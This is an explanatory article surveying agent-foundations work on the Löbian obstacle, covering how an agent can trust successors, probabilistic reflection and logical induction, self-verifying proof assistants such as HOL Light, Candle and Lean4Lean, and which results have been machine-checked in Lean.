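The theories Uₙ are consistent but prove false sentences. Suppose agents 0, 1, 2, … share the goal that one of them eventually presses a button. Agent n, which reasons in Uₙ, presses the button unless Uₙ proves that a later agent will press it.

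For every n, Uₙ proves that some agent after n presses the button. If agent n + 1 presses it, the claim holds. If agent n + 1 does not, then Uₙ₊₁ proves that some agent after n + 1 presses it, and the extra axioms imply that this is true. Every agent therefore leaves the button to its successors, and nobody ever presses it.

The argument applies beyond these particular theories to any computable sequence of theories containing PA in which each theory proves that the next one's theorems are true. At least one theory in any such sequence must prove a false sentence.

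The theories are still reliable for some goals. A consistent theory that contains PA proves no false Π1 sentence, because PA would refute that sentence by calculation. An agent could therefore rely on Uₙ for a goal such as "this program never prints a 7", but not for a goal that requires something to happen eventually.

A deadline also removes the paradox, because the last agent has no successor to leave the button to. Discounting works too. If the value of pressing the button halves each day, an agent always loses value by waiting. However, both changes make events after some date matter very little. A civilization that flourishes until that date and then dies out would count as almost as good as one that lasts, and many people would reject that.

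### Asking for a future proof

Payor's 2025 post *working through a small tiling result* changes what the parent has to prove. In it, a bot decides whether to accept a piece of chocolate and whether to accept another bot, Y, as its successor. The goal is for every bot in any chain of successors to accept the chocolate. A bot is good if it accepts the chocolate and accepts only good successors.

The first bot accepts the chocolate, and accepts Y if □good(Y). To accept itself, it would need a proof that □good(Y) → good(Y) for every Y. If Y refuses the chocolate, good(Y) is false, so the implication for that Y is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥. The bot therefore cannot accept itself.

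Now call a bot good\* if it accepts the chocolate and every successor it accepts is *provably* good\*. The second bot accepts the chocolate, and accepts Y if □good\*(Y). To show that this bot is good\*, we need

□good\*(Y) → □good\*(Y),

which is a tautology. The bot accepts itself.

The definition of good\* refers to itself only inside a box (the provability operator), so the diagonal lemma gives a formula that satisfies it. All such formulas are provably equivalent, so bots that use different ones still trust each other.

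Good\* is a weaker standard. A good\* bot is good only if the theory is sound, and the bot cannot prove the theory's soundness. People who already trust the theory have to supply this step themselves. The second bot also rejects some harmless successors, such as a bot that accepts Y when □□good\*(Y), because approving that bot would require □□good\*(Y) → □good\*(Y).

Payor calls the method brittle and says the idea is at least 13 years old. Payor thinks the trouble comes from using a proof of fixed length to justify trust in future proofs of any length. On a personal website updated in 2026, Payor describes continuing work on models of proof in which Löb's theorem fails.

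### Probabilities instead of proofs

Another approach gives up certainty. Tarski's theorem says that a consistent theory containing arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. In 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found what *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes as a loophole. They showed that a function P can assign coherent probabilities to sentences that mention P itself, and that the probabilities it assigns to statements about its own values can be almost exactly right. For any sentence A, if P(A) lies strictly between a and b, then P gives probability 1 to the sentence "P(A) lies strictly between a and b".

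To see how this avoids paradox, take a sentence G equivalent to "P(G) is less than 1/2".

- If P(G) were less than 1/2, P would be certain of that, so it would be certain of G, and P(G) would be 1.
- If P(G) were more than 1/2, P would be certain of that too, so it would be certain that G is false, and P(G) would be 0.

So P(G) is exactly 1/2. For every interval around 1/2, however small, P gives probability 1 to the statement that P(G) lies in it. But P gives the statement that P(G) is below 1/2 a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

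The proof uses a fixed-point theorem to show that P exists, but it gives no way to compute P. The procrastination paradox also returns, because agents that reason with P can be confident that one of them will press the button even though none of them does.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, gives a method for assigning probabilities to logical sentences that a computer can run, though far too slowly to be practical. It treats the probabilities as prices in a market where traders bet on sentences, and the prices change each day. No efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. In the limit, theorems have probability 1, refutable sentences have probability 0, and the probability that one of two incompatible sentences is true equals the sum of their probabilities.

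Logical inductors also have a self-trust property. Roughly, if a logical inductor conditions on its later self giving a sentence A a probability above p, its present probability for A is at least about p. This property does not require the inductor to assert that all its future beliefs are true.

The guarantee holds only in the limit. Payor notes that an inductor's beliefs could still be badly wrong or manipulated at first, as long as the total disturbance over all time is finite. Demski and colleagues add that its early beliefs can be almost anything. The guarantee is also about beliefs, while a tiling result has to cover actions. Sam Eisenstat has proved a limited tiling result for decisions based on logical induction.

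### Agents that maximize expected utility

Demski and colleagues prove tiling theorems for agents that choose actions by their expected utility. In their terms, an agent trusts its later self if it does not prefer to modify that self. The agents use updateless decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in.

In one version of this theory, the agent chooses a complete policy at once, with an action for every possible observation. If the value of a policy depends only on its outward behaviour, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because some policy without self-modification behaves the same way. But this agent makes only one decision, so it never has to trust a later decision.

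The other version chooses each action separately and can fall into traps. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets 10 dollars for pressing green both times, 5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it presses red this time too. It would then do better by modifying itself to choose a complete policy, so a tiling theorem for this version has to assume no such traps exist.

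Under that assumption and several others, Demski and colleagues prove that the second agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The agent knows that its later choice will follow its decision rule, but does not need to know what that choice will be. Each self-modification can change the response to only one other observation and cannot force further modifications.

The most demanding assumption is that the agent values its best later choice at least as highly as it would if it knew which action that was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing what it is. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens this assumption by allowing an error of ε, so the agent may prefer a self-modification, but by no more than ε. Long-run tiling still requires the error to shrink to zero as the agent learns, for all the available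 self-modifications together.

### Does trust need a proof at all?

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that AI's recent successes have come from statistical learning, not logic. Proofs about the world also depend on assumed probabilities, for example about the environment and the reliability of the agent's memory, so they are no more reliable than statistical calculations.

This objection is right about proofs concerning the physical world. But small risks add up over a long chain of successors. If each generation has a 1% chance of going wrong, the chance that a hundred generations all go right is about 37%. A commenter on *working through a small tiling result* suggests requiring the risk to fall from one generation to the next. With risks of 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, the total never reaches 2%. Payor replies that this helps only if there is a good reason to trust the probabilities.

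Replacing proof with belief does not by itself avoid the problem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences. One of them, KD45, assumes that an agent never believes a contradiction (□⊥ → ⊥). It also has necessitation, axiom K and axiom 4, so Löb's theorem applies and yields ⊥. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid this. Probabilistic belief can avoid it for a different reason, since, as noted earlier, it does not obey axiom K.

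Often a parent does not need to trust its successor's proofs. If the successor's code has no instruction for opening a valve, the parent can prove that the successor will never open it, just as programmers prove facts about other software. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* mentions a similar option for self-modifying machines, restricting which parts of their code they may rewrite. However, the machine then cannot improve the protected parts, which may include its logic.

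Another suggestion, from a commenter on Demski's *seeking collaborators*, is to keep the learning algorithm fixed and let only what it learns become more powerful. Demski replies that if we don't understand what such a system has learned, we can't rule out that it contains agents with their own views about self-improvement.

Demski has nevertheless lost interest in tiling based on Löb's theorem, because probabilistic results seem strong enough and their solutions look less suspicious. Demski also thinks proving safety properties of a whole system is better than proving that each action is safe. Reasoning like Löb's may still matter for cooperation between agents, where Demski hopes to use Payor's lemma instead of Löb's theorem.

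*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also accepts that the Löbian obstacle rules out a full proof that a successor is trustworthy, and requires only approximate trust over a limited period. On this view, the obstacle limits recursive self-improvement but does not make it impossible.

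## Can a proof assistant verify itself, and does that help with self-trust?

A proof assistant can check much of its own design, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it cannot prove that its logic is consistent unless that logic is inconsistent. Developers therefore either prove that a weaker version of the logic is consistent, or prove that the full logic is consistent using an extra assumption, such as the existence of a very large set.

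*Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) uses the second method to show how a system could approve an unlimited series of successors that all reason in the same logic. The extra assumption has to come from outside the series.

### Weaker logics and larger sets

The provers HOL Light and HOL4 use higher-order logic (HOL), in which every expression has a type, such as the two truth values, the "individuals", or the functions from one type to another. One axiom states that there are infinitely many individuals.

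HOL Light's kernel is about 400 lines of code in the language OCaml. In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006), John Harrison described most of that kernel inside HOL Light and proved two results:

- HOL without the axiom of infinity is consistent.
- Full HOL is consistent, given a new axiom that a certain large set exists.

Both proofs build a model in which every type is a set. Without the axiom of infinity, the model needs only one individual, so every type is finite and the whole model fits inside the natural numbers. With the axiom, the model needs the set of natural numbers, the set of all its subsets, the set of all subsets of that, and so on. HOL cannot prove that any single set is large enough to hold all of these, so Harrison added the existence of such a set as an axiom. The standard set theory ZF already proves that such a set exists, so set theorists would find the added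 axiom modest.

The first result covers most of what had worried Harrison. Almost all bugs in HOL provers had involved renaming variables, and they led to contradictions with or without the axiom of infinity. For example, a function might ignore its input x, a truth value, and return a different variable that is also called x but has type α. If a prover replaces α with the type of truth values without renaming either variable, the function will return its input instead. Harrison's proof confirmed that HOL Light's complicated renaming procedure avoids this mistake.

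A bug in HOL Light could in principle have caused it to accept an invalid proof of its own correctness. Harrison thought it unlikely that a bug nobody had seen elsewhere would affect this particular proof, and pointed out that Isabelle can recheck HOL Light's proofs. The verification also left out the rules for defining new constants and types, and ignored some features of OCaml, such as mutable strings.

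### From the rules to the machine code

Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, add the missing rules for definitions and separate soundness from consistency. A rule is sound if its conclusion is true in every model where its premises are true. One can prove HOL's soundness in HOL4 without showing that any model exists. Proving consistency does require a model, and for full HOL they obtain one only by assuming that a universe of sets satisfies Zermelo's axioms, including infinity. This assumption is a hypothesis of the theorem, so HOL4 itself needs no new axiom.

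They then produced a kernel in CakeML, a programming language whose meaning is defined in HOL, and proved that the kernel's functions construct only true theorems. In the process, they found several errors in an older formal description of HOL's semantics.

The prover Candle extends this verification to machine code. *Candle* (Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar, 2025) describes it as a clone of HOL Light with a proof that every fact the machine code exports is valid in HOL. CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* explains that the guarantee covers only what Candle prints on a special channel that its kernel controls.

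The developers verified Candle in HOL4, so it has not verified itself. Kumar and colleagues had suggested that a verified prover could replay the proof of its own correctness. They added that this would not be conclusive, since a broken prover might accept an incorrect proof.

### Rocq and Lean

Rocq and Lean use richer type theories, in which checking a proof can involve running computations. The consistency of such a theory often follows from normalization, the property that every computation ends. We therefore can't expect Rocq to prove normalization for its own full logic.

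MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, aims to verify Rocq in Rocq. *Touring the MetaCoq Project (Invited Paper)* (Sozeau, 2021) presents a realistic type checker with a proof that it is correct and complete for Rocq's underlying calculus. The proof assumes normalization, as *Martin-Löf à la Coq* (2023) notes. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) adds that MetaCoq also took the guard checker as an axiom. The guard checker rejects recursive definitions that might never finish, and it has had soundness bugs. Barras and Werner (1997) did not assume normalization, but their proof covered a smaller logic without inductive types, which are types such as the natural numbers whose members are built in stages.

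Lean4Lean is a second kernel for Lean, written in Lean. It can check the whole of Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, and takes 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel. Nobody can prove that Lean's type checking always terminates, because Coquand and Abel found an expression on which the computation runs forever. Lean4Lean stops after 1,000 nested calls, which is enough for Mathlib. Carneiro aims to prove that whatever the kernel accepts follows Lean's rules. Gödel's theorem does not rule out such a proof, because the proof would not show that the rules are consistent.

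The proof is incomplete. Carneiro (2025) reports verifying parts of the kernel and finding one soundness bug. The remaining work needs unique typing, the property that an expression has essentially only one type. Carneiro's earlier pen-and-paper proof of this property contained an error, and according to *Encoding Lean's Type Theory in Dedukti* (2026), work on a proof for all of Lean was still under way in September 2026.

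Carneiro had also shown on paper that Lean's logic is consistent relative to ZFC set theory with any finite number of "inaccessible" cardinals, a kind of very large infinite size. That argument does not directly cover some features added in Lean 4. According to the POPL talk abstract *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026), nobody had mechanized a soundness proof by January 2026.

The largest theoretical gap that Carneiro names is the treatment of inductive types. Kumar found a kernel bug in this area in July 2026, and the developers' account quoted by skybrian lists Lean4Lean as affected too. A second kernel gives less protection where its code closely follows the first. A later bug affected both the official kernel and nanoda, but Lean's developers believe Lean4Lean did not have it.

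### From "provable" to "true" in HOL4

A verified checker accepts only correct proofs. An agent that delegates also needs to know that what its successor proves is true, and this is what Fallenstein and Kumar automated for HOL. They call the logic that HOL4 runs "outer HOL" and the copy of it defined inside HOL4 "inner HOL". Let □φ mean that inner HOL proves its copy of the sentence φ. For a suitable φ, their program produces this theorem of outer HOL:

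If there is an inaccessible cardinal larger than the type of individuals, then □φ → φ.

An uncountable cardinal κ is inaccessible if every set smaller than κ has fewer than κ subsets, and every union of fewer than κ such sets is also smaller than κ. Assuming that such a cardinal exists is more than the proof needs, but set theorists have studied the assumption thoroughly.

The proof has two steps:

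1. By the soundness theorem of Kumar and colleagues, if □φ holds, then the copy of φ is true in every model of inner HOL.
2. The program builds a particular model in which the copy of φ is true exactly when φ is. So φ is true.

The second step took most of the effort. In inner HOL, "successor" is only a name, and the model has to connect it with the actual successor function of outer HOL. Fallenstein and Kumar represent each value of outer HOL by a set in the model, and label the sets so that values of different types never have the same set. The program then works through φ from its smallest parts upwards. For each part, it produces a HOL4 theorem that the meaning of the part's inner copy in the model is the set representing the part's value in outer HOL.

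Some constants, such as equality, exist for infinitely many types. The program deals only with the finitely many versions that φ uses. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) names HOL's treatment of such constants and types as the main source of difficulties that the earlier theory had not revealed. The automation takes about 1,800 lines of code, supported by about 1,000 lines of proof.

The theorem holds even when φ is false, and then implies that inner HOL does not prove φ. When φ is ⊥, this means that inner HOL is consistent. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, because outer HOL has an assumption that inner HOL lacks.

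The same difference prevents an agent from repeating the argument. φ cannot mention the type that serves as the universe of sets, because a copy of that type would have to fit inside itself. If proofs in inner HOL can assume one inaccessible cardinal, outer HOL needs two, and so on. This produces the same chain of weaker and weaker theories. The prover Nuprl has a reflection rule of this kind. Each use of the rule has a level and can rely only on uses at lower levels.

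### How a system approves its successor

Fallenstein and Kumar's example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. If updates must leave the replacement mechanism unchanged, one reflection theorem is enough. The system requires a proof that the new version is safe until the next replacement, and checks that the mechanism is the same. If updates can also change the mechanism, the argument has to work again for every later version.

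Model polymorphism makes this possible by leaving the number of large cardinals as a variable. Two definitions are necessary:

- **L(t)** states that the universe of sets contains a chain of t inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the one before. L(0) only requires the universe to be at least as large as the type of individuals.
- **Safe(t, v)** states that version v, and any versions it permits, behave safely through t updates.

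The system installs v only if it has a HOL proof of the following condition:

(∗) For every t, L(t) → Safe(t, v).

Fallenstein and Kumar's program proves a matching reflection theorem that covers all versions v at once: if inner HOL proves (∗) for v, then L(t + 1) → Safe(t, v) holds for every t.

Now let v₀ be the first system. Its designers want to prove (∗) for v₀ itself:

| Step | Claim | Reason |
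|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe(0, v₀) | Ordinary verification, ignoring updates |
| 2 | v₀ installs v only if HOL proves (∗) for v | v₀'s update rule |
| 3 | If L(t + 1), then Safe(t, v) for every such v | Reflection theorem |
| 4 | If L(t + 1), then Safe(t + 1, v₀) | Step 3, with the update to v as one more update |
| 5 | For every t, L(t) → Safe(t, v₀) | Steps 1 and 4 |

Line 5 is (∗) for v₀, so the first system meets the standard it sets for its successors. A successor with the same update rule can meet it by the same argument.

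Löb's theorem does not block this, because the reflection theorem does not have the form □φ → φ. Its conclusion assumes L(t + 1) where (∗) assumes only L(t), so it is weaker than (∗). Each use of reflection uses up one cardinal, but it also leaves one fewer update to account for, so the two changes cancel.

### Does trust still weaken with each generation?

Every generation proves theorems in HOL and has to satisfy (∗), so the logic does not get weaker and a successor can be as strong as its parent. However, the guarantee for t updates still depends on t inaccessible cardinals, so someone who accepted only three would have a guarantee for three updates.

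A guarantee that covers any number of updates requires L(t) to hold for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that one can construct a model of HOL where this is true by assuming a Mahlo cardinal, an inaccessible cardinal κ with κ inaccessible cardinals below it. This is a much stronger assumption, though not an unusual one in set theory.

No system in the series can prove the assumption. The designers can't give each successor "L(t) for every t" as an axiom either, because a parent with the same axiom would face the Löbian obstacle again. The assumption has to remain a condition inside (∗), and people who accept it have to draw the final conclusion themselves. With Payor's good\* bots, people likewise had to trust the theory themselves.

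This answers the logical part of the trust problem quite well for anyone who accepts the large cardinals. It applies to goals that require something never to happen, such as never overwriting a file, because any violation would occur after finitely many updates. It does not apply directly to goals that require something to happen eventually, as in the procrastination paradox.

The prover Milawa avoids the extra assumption by replacing its proof checker only when it has a proof that every sentence the new checker accepts was already provable under the old one. This condition concerns provability rather than truth, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent Milawa from meeting it. Myreen and Davis verified Milawa in HOL4 down to its machine code, which was possible without assuming a large cardinal because Milawa's logic is weaker than HOL. But the condition also means that a new checker can only make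 proofs easier to find or check, not prove new theorems. Fallenstein and Kumar suggested an extensible version of HOL that would instead require a proof that the new checker accepts only true sentences.

They left that version, and a working self-modifying system, for future work. They implemented only the HOL4 automation that proves the reflection theorems, including the one for model polymorphism. The operating system was only an illustration, and MIRI said the next goal was to build toy agents that use model polymorphism.

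To verify such a system, its designers need a sound proof checker and a reflection theorem for its logic. Candle now provides such a checker for HOL. The designers would also have to define Safe for an actual system and prove step 1 for its first version, and model polymorphism helps with neither task.

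## How much of the agent-foundations literature on proof-based agents has been checked?

Only a small part of the agent-foundations literature on proof-based agents has been machine-checked, and most of that part is about cooperation. Lean has checked that bounded FairBots cooperate, and HOL Light can decide the modal formulas behind any single match between modal agents. Löb's theorem, which underlies the Löbian obstacle, has also been machine-checked. The results on endless chains of successors, probabilistic self-trust and logical induction seem to have been proved only on paper.

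### An inventory

The table gives each result one of four statuses. A result is "reducible" if it follows from a modal formula that a verified prover can decide, together with a short argument connecting the formula to the agents. A result marked "no check found" may still have been checked somewhere. Web searches for mechanizations of logical induction and reflective oracles turned up none. The evidence is weaker for the other results with this status. Recent papers on mechanized agents and provability logic do not mention a check, but there might be one elsewhere, such as in Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs.

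| Result | Status | Missing ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of modal agents | Checked in part | Proof lengths; a definition of running a program |
| A single match between modal agents | Reducible | A proof that the agents satisfy the modal equations |
| Payor's lemma | Reducible | None |
| Bounded Löb theorem | Checked for h(k) = k | Other budgets; an explicit threshold |
| Cooperation of bounded FairBots | Checked | An explicit threshold |
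| 78 matches among twelve bounded programs | Checked in part (69) | Bounds on the length of consistency proofs |
| The five-dollar mistake | Reducible | A definition of the agent and its environment |
| Spurious proofs in a search ordered by length | No check found | Proof-length bounds for particular environments |
| Löbian obstacle | Checked | A definition of the agents |
| Endless chains of successors; procrastination paradox | No check found | Provability in the nth theory of a sequence, with n as a variable |
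| Payor's good\* bots | No check found | A definition of the bots |
| Model polymorphism | Checked in part | An actual system with a definition of "safe" |
| Tiling for agents that maximize expected utility | No check found | A formal model of policies and self-modification |
| Probabilistic reflection | No check found | Coherent probabilities over sentences |
| Reflective oracles | No check found | Random programs that can consult the oracle |
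| Logical induction | No check found | Prices for sentences, and a market of computable traders |

The first row rests on Berns's Lean library. Duclaux and colleagues describe only the part on modal agents, but the library is called Formalized Agent Foundations, so it may cover other rows too. Lean Reservoir's summary of Saitou and Noguchi's library, Foundation, lists no results about agents.

Payor's lemma is a rule, while a prover decides formulas, so it needs a small translation. Let H be the hypothesis □(□x → x) → x. The six-line proof uses H once as it stands and once inside a box, so it shows that the basic modal logic K proves

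(H ∧ □H) → x.

HOLMS, the HOL Light library, has a full decision procedure for K and can check this directly.

The five-dollar mistake reduces to Henkin's equation, which appeared earlier. Let p be the sentence "the agent takes the 5 dollars". The agent takes them exactly when PA proves S, the sentence (A = 5 → U = 5) ∧ (A = 10 → U = 0). PA can verify what each action pays, so it can simplify S. The first half is always true. The second half is true exactly when the agent does not take the 10 dollars, because taking them would pay 10, not 0. So S is equivalent to p, and the agent's rule becomes p ↔ □p, whose only solution is "true".

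The example about counterfactuals, where action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent, also reduces to GL. Its main step, □¬□⊥ → □⊥, is the contrapositive of the formalized second incompleteness theorem, which HOL Light's GL tactic has proved.

### What the unchecked results need

More work in Lean would not be enough to decide the nine undecided matches between bounded programs, because they depend on the open question about short consistency proofs. Duclaux and colleagues checked this dependence in Lean. For example, if DUPOC can prove within k symbols that CupodTrollBot's search fails, then the proof system S can prove, in only slightly more than k symbols, that it has no proof of a contradiction about k symbols long. The match between CUPOD and CIMCIC depends on two such questions, and Lean has checked which of the three possible outcomes follows from each combination of answers.

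The results on chains of successors need tools that Saitou and Noguchi list as future work, including reflection principles, which are axioms of the form □σ → σ. Each theory in a descending chain has these axioms about the next theory. Lean could probably handle any one such theory already. But in the current library the user fixes a theory before defining its box, while the procrastination paradox needs one arithmetical formula for "the nth theory proves x", with n as a variable.

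The consistency proof for the never-ending sequence Uₙ also requires Gödel's second theorem for the set theory ZF, but the Lean theorem covers only theories in the language of arithmetic. Saitou and Noguchi expect to get around this by mechanizing an interpretation, a translation that turns every theorem of PA into a theorem of ZF. They know of no earlier mechanization of interpretability in any proof assistant.

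A parent might settle for trusting its successor only about sentences of limited complexity, but it would still need a stronger theory than the successor's. The theorem on how much stronger that theory must be requires partial truth definitions, which the library also lacks.

Payor's good\* bots look much easier to check. The definition of good\* is a formula that refers to its own code and has a free variable for the bot, and Lean already has a version of the diagonal lemma for such formulas. Once someone defines the bots and what it means for one to accept another, the main step is a tautology.

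The probabilistic results require a different kind of foundation, such as a reflective oracle, which answers questions about the output probabilities of programs that can consult the same oracle. It may answer at random in borderline cases. The post *new paper on reflective oracles and grain of truth* introduces a paper on how several agents can have consistent models of one another and learn about each other. The post also corrects one of the paper's proofs, where the words "with O-access" should not appear. A proof assistant would probably have caught this error, because each machine's definition would have to specify whether the machine can call the oracle.

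### FairBot against itself in Lean

The 2026 Lean libraries contain everything needed to prove in PA that two FairBots cooperate. Foundation contains the arithmetic, and FormalizedFormalLogic's separate *ProvabilityLogic* package contains the modal logic.

Suppose the two FairBots have different source code. We need sentences A for "the first cooperates" and B for "the second cooperates". The simultaneous diagonal lemma takes two formulas, each with free variables x and y for the codes of A and B. If the formula for A is "y is provable" and the formula for B is "x is provable", the lemma gives sentences A and B for which PA proves A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A.

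**2. Prove the modal theorem.** Let E be the formula (p ↔ □q) ∧ (q ↔ □p). GL proves

(E ∧ □E) → (p ∧ q).

To see this, suppose E ∧ □E is true at a point x of a finite GL-model. By transitivity, it is also true at every point that x leads to. At those with no outgoing arrows, □p and □q are true, so E makes p and q true. If p and q are true at every point that y leads to, then □p and □q are true at y, so E makes p and q true there too. Repeating this step eventually shows that p and q are true at x. Lean's theorem on the equivalent descriptions of GL turns this argument about models into a proof in GL.

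**3. Transferring the theorem to PA.** Solovay's theorem for PA is `LogicGL.eq_provabilityLogic_peano_arithmetic` in Lean, and this step requires only soundness, the easy half. The realization that maps p to A and q to B translates E into a sentence E\*, and PA then proves (E\* ∧ □E\*) → (A ∧ B).

**4. Remove the assumptions.** By step 1, PA proves E\*. By D1, it also proves □E\*. So PA proves A ∧ B.

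Going through GL is optional for this match, since one could apply the mechanized Löb's theorem directly to A ∧ B, as in the earlier four-line proof. It is more useful for matches with PrudentBot and more complicated agents, where only step 2 becomes harder and a prover can do that step.

HOL Light's tactic would prove the formula in step 2 automatically, but the result would be a HOL Light theorem, so a Lean user would have to prove it again in Lean. The Lean library has its own labelled calculus, with a proof that the proof search terminates, but Saitou and Noguchi explain that the way they had to prove termination prevents users from running the search as a tactic.

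Step 1 also defines the moves for one match only. In the work of Barasz and colleagues, an agent is a single formula that can play anyone. The version of the diagonal lemma that suits good\* works here too. It supplies a formula F for which PA proves, for every y, that F(y) holds exactly when PA proves the sentence we get by substituting F's code into the formula with code y. This F is FairBot. When it plays an exact copy of itself, its move is the sentence F(⌜F⌝), and the definition becomes

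F(⌜F⌝) ↔ □F(⌜F⌝).

So FairBot's cooperation with its own copy is Henkin's 1952 question again, and Löb's theorem answers it.

### From sentences to programs

In these four steps, "cooperates" is only a name for the sentence A. To reach a conclusion about software, someone has to define programs and how they run, write the claim "program X outputs C against program Y" as a formula of arithmetic, and prove in PA that this formula satisfies FairBot's equation.

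A FairBot program with no bound on its proof search would run forever against DefectBot, so it would never output "defect". Against another FairBot, it would eventually find a proof that its opponent cooperates, and then cooperate.

Duclaux and colleagues filled this gap for bounded agents by defining an evaluator, `EvalGraph`, that relates a program, its opponent and an amount of "fuel" to an action. Fuel limits the computation, so evaluation stops even when programs simulate each other. A program plays an action if some amount of fuel is enough to produce it, and more fuel never changes the action.

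The evaluator is a relation in arithmetic, so S can prove facts about it. The sentence DUPOC tries to prove therefore refers to the same evaluator that determines DUPOC's move.

To make a FairBot that could run in practice, someone would write it in an ordinary programming language with a faster search, then prove that the code makes the same moves as the original FairBot. The verification of Candle, a proof checker, was extended to machine code in a similar way.

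### The cost, and the role of AI

Saitou and Noguchi mechanized both incompleteness theorems and Solovay's first theorem between 2023 and 2025, without any AI-generated code. They point to the commits that first completed each proof, so others can verify this. AI contributed to some later proofs in modal and provability logic, including the classification of provability logics.

Duclaux and colleagues relied on AI from the start, and their records show how quickly the work went:

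| Step | Days with commits | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Define S and prove the bounded Löb theorem, assuming D3 with proof lengths | 4 | 23,000 |
| Prove that version of D3 | 5 | 96,000 |
| Matches between the twelve programs | 8 | 20,000 |
| Programs with partial information | 2 | 14,000 |
| Reorganization and audit | 5 | 6,000 |

For comparison, Paulson's development of both incompleteness theorems has 12,400 lines. Line count is now a poor measure of human effort, since an AI agent can write a long, repetitive proof in a few days and the kernel can check it without anyone reading it. For many of the unchecked results in the inventory, finding good definitions may be harder than writing the proofs.

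Duclaux and colleagues copied the ten basic definitions into one file to make them easier to review, and the compiler checks that the copies agree with the originals. Another file lists the Lean theorem or script behind every statement, table and figure in the paper.

In both projects, people chose the definitions and the main statements. The pipeline in *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* relies more on AI, because it starts from a description of a strategy in ordinary language. If the AI mistranslates the description, it can produce a valid proof about a different strategy, and the kernel cannot detect the mistake. The 40 outcomes that the pipeline reproved are better evidence of its ability to prove statements than of its ability to translate descriptions, because people had already written correct versions of those statements.

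### Is the checked statement the intended one?

*Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) recommends that the verifier check the answer and a human check the question. The literature on proof-based agents shows why the question needs checking.

DIMCID's description, "defect if my cooperation implies your defection", suggests a cautious agent that would cooperate with anyone harmless. But the formal version reads "implies" as material implication, so it defects against everyone once k is large. The Lean proof is correct about the formal version, which is not the agent the description suggests. Mechanization helped here by exposing an overlooked consequence of the definition.

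In the table of outcomes that Duclaux and colleagues use to find equilibria, DUPOC defects against DBot while DBot cooperates. This match is one of the undecided ones, so they fill in the entry by convention and clearly mark it as an assumption. Anyone who copied the table without the marks would wrongly present this outcome as checked in Lean.

A formal statement can match its informal description and still not apply to the systems people care about. The post *Agent foundations* observes that mathematicians need not ask whether their axioms reflect anything in reality, while researchers in agent foundations use mathematics to understand something in the real world. A theorem about DUPOC is useful to these researchers only with a separate argument that some real agents resemble it.

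That argument is currently weak because language models do not usually decide whether to cooperate by searching for formal proofs about each other's weights. Duclaux and colleagues call their own programs toys and describe bridging the gap between them and large neural networks as a main task for future work. They suggest that interpretability research, which studies a model's internal computations, might identify features that let other agents reason about what the model will do.

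They also expect frontier language models to cooperate more when they know more about each other, as the programs in their simulations do. Researchers could test this by varying how much real models know about each other. If the prediction failed, every Lean theorem about DUPOC would still be correct, but there would be less reason to use DUPOC as a model of AI systems.

Similar questions apply to the results that nobody seems to have mechanized. A checked proof about logical induction would establish that its market has the properties Garrabrant and colleagues derived, but whether a market of traders describes rational belief well would remain a philosophical question. The mathematics of the Löbian obstacle is settled, but people still disagree about whether an AI system would ever need to prove that its successor is trustworthy.
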